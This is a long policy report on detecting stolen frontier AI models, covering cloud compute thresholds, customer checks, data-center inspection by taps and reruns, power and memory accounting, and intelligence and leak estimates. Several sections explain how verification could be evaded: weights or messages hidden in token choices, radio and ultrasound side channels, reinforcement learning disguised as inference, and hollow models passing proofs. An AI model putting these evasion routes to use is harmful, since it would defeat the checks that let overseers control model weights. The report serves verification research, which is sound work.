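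A stolen model is much harder for this approach to detect, because the thief doesn't need a large training run. The speed limit is equivalent to roughly 800 to 1,100 H100s. A customer with 100 H100s would stay well below it and need more than 30 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Even if its chips had run at their full rated speed, DeepSeek's R1 training would have used about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the lower threshold. The fast connections between its servers might have marked it as potential training, but its total operations would not have triggered an inspection.

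*Governing Through the Cloud* calculates that a developer would have to split a frontier training run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold, and argues that finding that many would be very difficult. A thief who needs only one server would stay below it without splitting anything, and could choose from many small providers that could never host frontier training. Seferis and Fist acknowledge a related gap in their method, which wouldn't catch someone removing the safety training from a model with published weights because this takes so little compute.

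### Could a provider scan for the stolen weights?

A provider would have to examine the weights themselves to identify the model. The simplest way is to compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a provider could check the files its customers store against hashes supplied by an AI company. The company would not have to reveal its weights. Cloud companies already search for known child sexual abuse images this way.

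Changing one number in the file changes its hash, so exact matching is easy to defeat. A thief might do this unintentionally by rounding the weights to 4 bits to save memory. A more tolerant scan could compare the weights themselves, since light fine-tuning usually leaves most of them close to their original values. But the provider would need reference data from the model's owner, and larger changes could defeat this comparison too.

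Encryption is a more serious obstacle. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a study of how American constitutional law would apply to such oversight, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all encrypt stored data, and customers of Amazon and Microsoft can keep the keys themselves. All three also offer confidential computing, which protects data while it is being used by running the work in an isolated part of the hardware that the cloud company's own staff can't read. A provider could refuse to offer this for AI chips, but hospitals, banks and AI developers have good reasons to want it. Developers use it to protect their weights from theft.

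Hardware could in principle confirm facts about a job without exposing its data. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this into AI chips and servers would take two to four years.

American privacy law would probably treat voluntary scanning more leniently than government-ordered scanning. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned files for abuse images, because the law required Google to report any it found but not to look for them. Lu argues that if a law forced providers to inspect customers' data, courts might treat the providers as government agents subject to the Fourth Amendment. Forcing providers to write decryption tools could also violate the First Amendment.

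A cloud company could more easily show its own business reason for protecting AI weights. Google develops frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in companies that do. Their terms of use also forbid illegal activity. But appeals courts disagree about whether, after a match, officials need a warrant to open a flagged file that no employee has looked at. Lu expects courts to give much less protection to routine usage records, such as how many chips a customer rented and for how long.

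### Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan

Chinese companies rent large numbers of American-designed chips abroad. Tan reports that in December 2025 Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 Nvidia B200s (roughly 34,000 H100-equivalents) through a cloud company in Japan. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. American law allowed all of this when Tan wrote in May 2026, and Chinese companies could even rent chips inside the United States.

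Nothing in Tan's account suggests that these companies ran stolen models, but an unauthorized job would hardly stand out in rentals this large. A single server of eight B200s would make up about 0.05 percent of Tencent's chips in Japan. Tan plays down INF Tech's 2,300 chips because they are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Someone who already has the weights may only need to fine-tune.

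Tan also notes that lawful rentals can benefit American intelligence agencies, which can legally collect information about foreigners abroad from US cloud companies. A ban might push foreign customers toward providers that the agencies can't reach.

### American rules on customer checks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require companies that rent out AI chips to verify who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The reports would have included names, payment details and IP addresses. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal's AI provisions.

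Export controls have since brought requirements back. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for some chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires the Chinese recipient to check its customers rigorously so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely.

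Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the November 2026 regulation requires overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users, in addition to the license threshold of about 760 H100s. It also adds license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tencent's deal is about 45 times the threshold and INF Tech's about seven times, so new chip exports for similar deals would now need a license. Smaller cross-border rentals remain generally lawful. A customer with 100 H200s would use about an eighth of the threshold.

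The regulation works through chip exports because Commerce has little authority over rentals inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate remote use directly. The House passed it 369–22 in January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not become law by mid-November. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. A separate bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

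Customer checks would help most against a thief who rents under a real name or reuses an account that investigators already know. Tan points out that shell companies can hide a customer's owners and virtual private networks can hide its location. Tan suggests auditing customers whose rentals exceed a certain size, which would make the checks affordable but leave out the smallest deployments.

US law could also reach many data centers abroad through the American companies that run them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value but only 18 percent by number. The researchers could not identify an operator for over half of the projects. The large American-run sites matter most for frontier training, but a thief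 who needs one or two servers could rent them from a small local provider.

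## How can an inspector check which models a declared data center runs?

A treaty inspector has to confirm that a data center runs only the models on an agreed list. A cloud company can look at its own machines, but the inspector is checking someone else's, and the owner has good reasons to refuse a direct look. Its model weights are valuable trade secrets, its servers handle customers' private data, and the inspector may work for a rival state.

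Current proposals call for recording sealed evidence of everything the servers send and receive, then opening a small random sample under controlled conditions. These checks can't reveal a cluster that its owner never declared.

### One check from start to finish

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early version for training. Both sides would set up a small cluster they trusted, with no outside connection, and rerun pieces of a declared training run on it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organization, describes a system that also covers inference. A check would go roughly like this:

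1. The owner gives the inspector a hash (a file's fingerprint) of each declared model's weights and code, which commits the owner to those exact files.
2. Devices called network taps sit on the cables that connect the AI servers to the outside. They hash all the traffic and send the inspector only the hashes. The owner stores the traffic itself, along with a list of which job each piece belongs to.
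3. Days or months later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to feed the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers inside the data center.
4. These computers confirm that the traffic matches the hashes, then run the declared model again on the recorded input.
5. They compare the result with the recorded output and release only a verdict. If something is wrong, the verdict might identify the suspicious record by its hash.

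If an operator answered requests with a stolen model and attributed the answers to a permitted one, an inspector who reran the permitted model on those requests would get different text. If the operator altered the stored traffic to hide this, the traffic would no longer match its hash. A missing record would also fail the check.

The computers that rerun the jobs handle the owner's secrets, so neither side would accept machines built by the other. Cankaya proposes at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All receive the same input, and a verdict is released only if their results match. Each side can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy computation without trusting them, as long as the chips don't receive the recorded answer, because a rigged chip can't fake a match with an answer it doesn't have.

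A match shows that the declared model could have produced the output, but an operator might still invent a false history that fits. Baker and colleagues would add conditions, such as requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference. That would make it harder for an operator to register a stolen model as its own, since the operator would have no genuine training records to show.

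### How many jobs does the inspector have to rerun?

If the inspector reruns a randomly chosen fraction *p* of all jobs, and *n* of the jobs are forbidden, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the rate SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi, a server with eight H200s generates about 73 million tokens a day, or 73,000 answers if each is 1,000 tokens long. The table shows the chance of catching a stolen model that runs on one such server, assuming that every rerun of a forbidden job exposes the model.

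| Share of jobs rerun | Caught within a day | Caught within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 52% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 7% | 89% |

Rerunning one job in 10,000 would occupy about ten chips in a data center of 100,000, or fewer if the software is efficient. A rerun can process the whole recorded answer at once instead of generating it token by token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this is three to ten times faster.

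The inspector is less likely to catch the server if it runs agents on long tasks. At a million tokens per task, the server finishes fewer than 30 tasks a day, and sampling one task in 10,000 would have only about a 9 percent chance of catching it within a month. The inspector can avoid this problem by sampling short stretches of each task instead of whole tasks, which makes *n* large again.

Cankaya also calculates that if 3,000 random checks find no false records, an inspector can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the records are false, however large the data center is. But in a data center with 100,000 chips, 0.1 percent of the work is equivalent to the work of 100 chips, enough to run a stolen model for about 140 coding agents. Ruling out a single eight-chip server at the same confidence would take about 37,000 clean checks, which is still a modest number for an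 automated system.

These odds apply only to jobs that leave a record. If a hidden job's results never cross a tapped cable, or leave the data center disguised as something else, the inspector may have nothing to sample.

### Why might an honest rerun not match?

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are processing together.

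These differences occasionally change a word. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible choice, and the software picks one using a random number. A checker who knows the starting value, or seed, can reproduce the random number. But when two choices are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

*DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to judge whether the mismatches in the comparison are small enough to be rounding errors or whether the operator used a different model or settings. Rinberg and colleagues, who developed the method in parallel, report that it can detect within 300 tokens that an operator has secretly compressed a model to 4 bits, with an accuracy score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. A compressed copy behaves almost like the original, so an entirely different model should be easier to detect.

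Any tolerance for mismatches also leaves room for hidden messages, because an operator could choose among the acceptable words to encode data. Rinberg and colleagues studied how fast an attacker could smuggle out a model's weights this way, using four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, their method limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what the output could otherwise carry. At that limit, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They report the false alarm rate as 0.01 percent in one place and 0.01 (1 percent) in another.

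*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit to about 0.1 bits per token. In a data center with 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden channel could reach 40 megabits per second in the worst case, where every chip is busy and the operator manipulates every answer. A channel that size is far too large for the check to detect a small deployment. One server running a stolen model writes about 14 kilobits of text per second, at 17 bits per token, so the channel could carry the output of more than 2,000 such servers.

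Exact reruns would close most of this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that someone who knows the chip type, weights, software versions, division of work among chips and number of requests processed together can reproduce the rounding errors in common inference software to the last bit. Only the last of these changes while the model is running, so the owner has little extra to log. Cankaya and colleagues also reproduced the results on different Nvidia chips with a software emulator, so the inspector may not need identical hardware. The emulator is an unoptimized proof of concept, demonstrated on a 4-billion-parameter model. As a commercial-scale example, they cite DeepSeek's V4, whose published software gives repeatable results with reportedly little loss of speed.

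Training is harder to repeat exactly. *OVIG* (2026) compares the gradients from a rerun with the recorded ones and allows for the drift that different hardware normally causes. *ReplayAudit* (2026) checks outsourced fine-tuning. The trainer seals a record of every step, and the checker reruns randomly selected stretches. An inspector could in principle use such methods to check whether a declared fine-tuning job started from the declared weights.

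### Could a mathematical proof replace the rerun?

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular computation gave a particular result, without revealing the private data involved. Inspectors' computers therefore wouldn't have to handle the owner's weights or customer data. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to generate the proofs. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), generating a standard proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

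Checking only a sample reduces the computation needed. The system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Proving 3,000 such samples would take 28 days on one chip, or less than a day on 30. Newer systems are faster, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists one, Attestable, that handles a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on an H100. That is about 20 times zkLLM's speed, although on a newer chip.

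A proof establishes only the statement it proves. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites work showing that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge checks of inference with little computation. Like a rerun, a valid proof about one job also doesn't show that the chips did nothing else.

### Does the declared work explain all the chips' time?

Compute accounting compares the work an owner declares with the work the chips could have done. The inspector measures how much chip time a sample of the declared jobs needs, estimates the total for all declared jobs, and subtracts it from the site's capacity. If a server can write 850 tokens per second but the records show only 425, half its time is unexplained. The server may have been idle for that time because demand for inference rises and falls, so the inspector needs a way to tell an idle chip from a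 busy one.

Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter puts only a loose limit on how much computation a data center could be doing. On an A100, the energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. Even when the inspector knows the declared format, the energy varies by a factor of two. An operator whose declared work used less energy than the inspector allowed for could use the difference to run undeclared work.

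They expressed the result as the most hidden work that a meter could miss, divided by the chip's full capacity for declared work:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work that the meter could miss |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | up to 1.16 |
| Also the energy it uses, measured by rerunning it at the same clock speed | up to 0.34 |
| Also that the hidden work resembles one of two tested AI workloads | up to 0.071 |
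| Also that the chip was never cold and idle | up to 0.059 |

The first figure is above 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format. It is a theoretical limit, but in test runs Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity without exceeding the energy of an honest run. The lower figures require the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for measuring it independently is ready for use. If the lowest figure held across a data center of 100,000 chips, an operator could still hide the work of 5,900 chips. Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips and don't extend the result to whole facilities.

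An inspector can learn more from how a GPU's power draw changes over time than from the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the supply of one H200 and recorded 23 hours of current. A program fitted only to the declared work, with no examples of training, flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

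At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine the program's results with other evidence. The program also depends on an honest reference recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the recording, the program can later miss training without any sign that it has failed. More importantly for stolen models, Kimpson tested whether the program could recognize training, not whether it could tell one model's inference from another's. The test model had only 168 million parameters.

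Accounting for memory may work better, because a large model can't run at normal speed without it. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills about 44 percent of the fast memory in a server of eight H200s. In a memory challenge, the inspector fills all the supposedly free space with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces back. A server that had kept some of that space for a hidden model would have to fetch the missing data from elsewhere or recreate it, which takes longer. Cankaya estimates that filling the fast memory of a pod (a group of server racks) would take tens of minutes, and that checking its disks would take hours. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has shown that an inspector can use a probe on the network to tell whether the data is in one server's memory or a neighbor's.

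*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) applies the same idea to arithmetic. The inspector gives the chip calculations that are hard to send elsewhere and times the answers. A chip busy with other work would answer late. Both kinds of challenge interrupt normal service, so an inspector would probably use them on random servers at random times.

### The Secure Gateway Device

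A network tap has to satisfy both the inspector, who worries that the owner will slip hidden data past it, and the owner, who worries that it will leak secrets to the inspector. In a paper published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a Secure Gateway Device to address both concerns.

The device sits where outside traffic enters and leaves the data center, after the owner's equipment has removed the internet encryption. It does three things to the traffic:

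- **Rewriting.** Every packet of data has a header with some fields that the sender can fill freely, and these could carry a hidden message. The device replaces them with random numbers. Each side commits to its own number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result.
- **Retiming.** Gaps between packets could also encode a message, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
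- **Hashing.** It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the inspector. A glass splitter on the fiber gives the owner an identical copy, which the owner can check for anything besides hashes.

Both sides only have to inspect simple optical parts, so neither has to trust the other's processors. A splitter can be as basic as two glass fibers fused together. Cankaya argues that this is much more realistic than a chip both sides trust, because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

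The device can't remove messages hidden in the wording of the model's answers, and the 40-megabit estimate applies to these messages. An operator could also signal by faking hardware failures, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about one kilobit a day. The design is meant to keep a forbidden job's results from leaving the data center unnoticed. It doesn't stop the job from running or limit hidden data coming in.

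### Radio waves, pipes and power lines

Network taps are useless if the servers can communicate some other way, such as through a side channel, which is an unintended path for a signal. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the many that researchers have demonstrated. Ordinary computer memory has transmitted 100 kilobits per second by radio through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. Ultrasound has carried 180 kilobits per second across six meters of air, and vibrations have carried 17 megabits per second through a steel plate. Power cables and cooling water can also carry signals.

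MIRI doesn't try to block all of them completely. Its target is to keep each channel down to a few kilobits per second, using a basic formula from information theory:

Maximum data rate = range of frequencies × log₂(1 + signal strength ÷ noise strength)

A radio channel one gigahertz wide is limited to at most one kilobit per second only if the signal is more than a million times weaker than the noise. The inspector can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and raise the noise with jammers. Sensors programmed with the jammer's pattern can subtract it and check for any remaining signal. Guards, and inspectors on surprise visits, would look for hidden transmitters. Inspectors could also take some equipment apart.

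MIRI expects the parts to cost less than 1 percent as much as the monitored cluster. This estimate, based on three weeks of research, covers only materials, not guards, inspections or lost computing time. MIRI is unsure whether taking equipment apart would favor inspectors or a state that hides components very well.

Limiting side channels to a few kilobits per second does much more to prevent people from moving a model than from using one. At 5 kilobits per second, sending a trillion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter would take about 25 years. Inspectors looking for a stolen model could therefore concentrate on large uploads through the taps, storage devices that people carry in, and whatever was on the disks when monitoring began. But that rate could also carry about 290 tokens of text per second, the full output of nearly ten agents. If a stolen model is already inside,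 side-channel defenses alone won't keep its answers from getting out.

### Could reinforcement learning pass as permitted inference?

Most of the computation in reinforcement learning (RL) is inference, so a rule that allows inference but forbids training may be easy to evade. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a state that keeps about 5 percent of its chips in secret sites. Its declared data centers could generate attempts at the training tasks while the secret chips calculated the updates to the model. Prime Intellect openly divided the work for INTELLECT-2 in much the same way. Training can also use only a small selection of the best attempts, so restricting the flow of data between sites might not slow it much.

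The operator would still face two problems. The model changes as it learns, so its attempts stop matching the declared weights and a rerun could expose them. The operator also has to keep bringing updated weights into the monitored servers. The essay concludes that existing prototypes leave enough slack to get around both, but that any one of three stricter measures would probably make such training impractical with current algorithms:

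| Measure | Level needed | Results or estimates so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for the chips' work | more than 95% | 94% on one A100, under favorable assumptions |
| Limiting hidden data in the output | below 0.01% | below 0.5%, and possibly far less with exact reruns |
| Wiping the servers' memory | every few minutes | tens of minutes for one wipe |

The essay originally said that none of these was obviously feasible on short notice, but a later edit called memory accounting and reruns "probably workable." Exact reruns look most promising, because a single altered token would then be evidence.

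The thresholds are meant to slow a country's frontier training, and they are too loose to catch a small project with a stolen model. In a 100,000-chip data center, 5 percent is 5,000 chips, almost ten times as many as DeepSeek used for R1. Inspectors could leave that many unexplained, meet the first threshold, and still miss a serious reinforcement learning program. To catch one, they would have to account for individual servers, not just the site's total.

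### Should the chip report on itself?

Some chips can already use a secret key in their hardware to sign a statement of what software they have loaded. Such on-chip methods could identify a model more directly and cheaply than taps and reruns. A regulator checking a domestic company might reasonably rely on them, because the company didn't design the chip and probably can't alter it.

A rival state is harder to convince because it may suspect the chip's manufacturer of working with the other government and can't easily rule that out. Cankaya points to experiments in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon but not its circuit layout, making the change nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *OVIG* calls hardware attestation "important but incomplete" because attackers may still reach the protected work through flaws in the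 chip or the host computer. Ordinary activity counters, which Rahman and Tajdari used to recognize training in the cloud, are even weaker against a state because they depend on hardware and software the operator controls.

Off-chip methods avoid this problem and work with hardware already in use. In return, they need guards, sealed cabling and access to the building, and they infer what the chips are doing from the outside. Most of them are still at an early stage:

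| Part | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Network taps and fiber splitters | in commercial use; the German stock exchange operator uses 60 devices to record trading traffic |
| Reruns with a tolerance | tested on open models of up to 30 billion parameters |
| Exact reruns on different hardware | software prototype with a 4-billion-parameter model |
| Power signature check | tested on one chip |
| Memory wipes | early experiments |
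| Secure Gateway Device | design, with a software simulation about 2,500 times slower than a 100-gigabit link |
| Sealed rerun facility | design |
| Combined side-channel defenses | design based largely on existing components |

An agreement could start before all of these are ready. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that owners switch off any chips whose activity inspectors can't verify, and that inspectors continuously check that those chips stay off.

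## What can spies, informants and inspectors find out?

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, but the people who set up a hidden cluster know where it is. *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a study by the US National Academies, describes the most straightforward way for a state to cheat on a nuclear agreement as moving some existing weapons to a secret site and leaving them out of its declaration. A state could hold back AI chips in the same way. The study concluded that the surest way to find a secret weapons site is through human intelligence, such as a leak from someone who knows about it.

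Human sources include agents who secretly report to an intelligence service while keeping their jobs, defectors who leave, and whistleblowers who report wrongdoing to an authority or the press. Intelligence services also intercept communications and break into computers, and none of these methods depends on what a building looks like. For a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents that the operator isn't hiding, Koopmanschap and Barten rate information gathering, which includes informants, permits and sales records, as still partly effective, unlike physical search methods. They caution that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

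### Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar

Three secret nuclear sites show how such sources work. Natanz and Fordow in Iran are enrichment plants, where centrifuges concentrate the kind of uranium that can fuel a reactor or, at higher concentrations, a bomb. Al Kibar in Syria was a reactor suited to making plutonium.

| Site | Work began | Intelligence services knew its purpose | Public learned of it | Clue that mattered |
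|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | about 2000 | by mid-2002 at the latest | August 2002 | an exile group's informants, then uranium particles |
| Fordow | about 2006 | early 2009 | September 2009 | centrifuge infrastructure going into tunnels already under watch |
| Al Kibar | about 2001 | spring 2007 | April 2008 | photographs from inside the building |

On August 14, 2002, an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed the nuclear site at Natanz at a press conference in Washington. American officials later said they had already known about the site, but didn't say for how long. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear commitments, first visited in February 2003 and saw underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran told them it had never tested centrifuges with uranium. In August 2003, inspectors wiped surfaces at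 a Tehran workshop and found particles of enriched uranium, even though Iran had renovated the rooms. Iran then admitted the tests. The site had stayed out of public view for about two years, but the centrifuge program dated back to 1985.

Iran's Fordow enrichment plant is inside a mountain near Qom. Western intelligence services had watched the tunnels for several years but weren't sure what they were for. According to American officials, the evidence became convincing in early 2009, when Iran was preparing the site for centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on September 21, apparently after learning that it had been discovered, and the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly four days later.

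American analysts found the building at Al Kibar, Syria, in satellite images after noticing contacts between Syrian and North Korean nuclear officials. Its plain walls and roof hid the reactor's shape, so they could not tell what the building was. In March 2007 Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs of the interior from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Israel bombed the site on September 6, and the United States published the photographs the following April. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles there in June 2008, even though Syria had cleared the ruins.

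*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites the Israeli operation as an example of intelligence services finding an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues add that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on those agencies too.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They were wrong, partly because they relied on kinds of evidence that had worked elsewhere.

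An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed to have worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories but later admitted making this up. Purchase records showed that Iraq had sought tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA judged them to be centrifuge parts, while specialists at the US Energy Department correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. Documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries.

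UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made more than 700 inspections in under four months without finding an active weapons program. At one site they found a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories had used. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003, starting a war that killed well over 100,000 people. After a long search, American investigators concluded that Iraq had no weapons stockpiles and had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

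False leads could be a larger problem in detecting AI clusters, because an accurate report of servers in a locked warehouse can describe a lawful business. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 tips, ten of them about real covert clusters. If it initially screens out 90 percent of the false leads and keeps 90 percent of the real ones, it still has to investigate 99 innocent sites to find nine clusters.

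An innocent state would also find it harder to show that it had never run a covert cluster than to show that it had done no nuclear work. Nuclear work tends to leave particles, so clean samples are evidence that none took place. Inspectors who find an empty warehouse can tell only that it contains no chips now, and it could have held some earlier.

### Would an AI cluster leave similar clues?

Centrifuges need special metals, precise bearings and unusual power supplies. Few companies make these, and export controls cover them. In October 2003, American and British intelligence arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later. In *Signals in the Noise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes a two-year pilot project that used machine learning and public data to look for illicit nuclear trade.

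AI chips are also specialized, but buyers have lawful uses for millions of them. At the $50,000 per chip implied by the smuggling case described earlier, 100 H100s would cost $5 million, an ordinary payment for a technology company. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and compare them with customs data. As a precedent, they cite a bank's report that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. They acknowledge that shell companies can hide a buyer's identity.

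Public procurement documents can reveal which AI models a buyer uses. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* used three years of Chinese military procurement documents to show that the military was adopting models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. But these were openly available commercial models, and a unit running a stolen one would have good reason not to seek suppliers publicly.

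Skilled staff are scarcer than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development. An intelligence service could watch them for sudden changes in behavior. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A halt in publishing would be a weaker clue in AI, because leading companies already keep much of their research secret.

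These numbers also describe people who can advance the frontier, but running a finished model takes fewer skills. An engineer who has deployed large open-weight models could probably do much of the work, and a capable stolen model could help with the rest. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Searching for missing experts is therefore better suited to finding a secret research program than a group that only wants to use a stolen model.

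The theft may leave a better clue. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits is about 600 GB, so sending it takes 13 hours at 100 megabits per second, or more than five days at a tenth of that speed. The owner's logs may show the transfer, the account that read the files or the first computer that received them. A careful intruder can erase or avoid some of these records, and the first computer is unlikely to be the cluster itself. But even incomplete records would show investigators that a cluster may exist, which model it would run and roughly when to start looking.

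Without such a lead, spying from outside reveals little about computation. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think it can show the broad outline of a state's investment in chips and power but not reliably what the chips compute. An agent inside the project could find that out. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, expects in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical surveillance cheap and floods analysts with disinformation. Mulligan also notes that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where intelligence officers will meet their agents.

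### How does the number of people affect the chance of a leak?

The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, developed a simple model of how long a secret can last. Each person who knows has a small chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. If *N* people know throughout, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]).

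The part in square brackets is the yearly risk that at least one person gives the secret away. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* applies the same formula and explains its main assumption, that leaks are independent events whose probability doesn't depend on how long the secret has already lasted.

Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The results ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. The table applies both ends of that range to projects of different sizes. The staff numbers for GPT-4 and Gemini are the contributors that Baker and colleagues counted in the developers' papers, and the Manhattan Project's peak workforce comes from AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

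| People who know | Exposed within five years, lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (an assumed team running a stolen model) | 0.04% | 2% |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 0.6% | 29% |
| 1,254 (Gemini) | 3% | 73% |
| 129,000 (Manhattan Project) | 87% | over 99% |

At these rates, a team of 20 could expect to keep its secret for longer than the stolen model would be useful, but the rates are very uncertain. For PRISM, Grimes counted roughly the whole agency, about 30,000 people, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program, so the rate among those who did know must have been higher. On the other hand, all three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that never came out makes leaks look more common than they are.

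A fixed rate also leaves out people's reasons for talking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which is that a secret is likely to come out when people lose little and gain much by revealing it. Twenty well-paid loyalists under surveillance might be much less likely to leak than the model predicts, but a single resentful technician among them could make a leak much more likely. If rewards and protection raised the highest rate tenfold, the five-year risk for 20 people would rise from 2 to 21 percent.

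The model also measures public exposure, but a searcher needs only one private source. The Manhattan Project stayed largely out of the newspapers until August 1945, but by then the Soviet Union had learned its general outlines and many technical details. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds that ideology motivated most of the spies. Some people might similarly report an AI project because they think it is dangerous, as the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests. That motive would probably be weaker in a group that only runs an existing model.

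### Rewards and interviews

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Five include whistleblower protections, and four include interviews or other human intelligence. Most borrow from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people received $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds.

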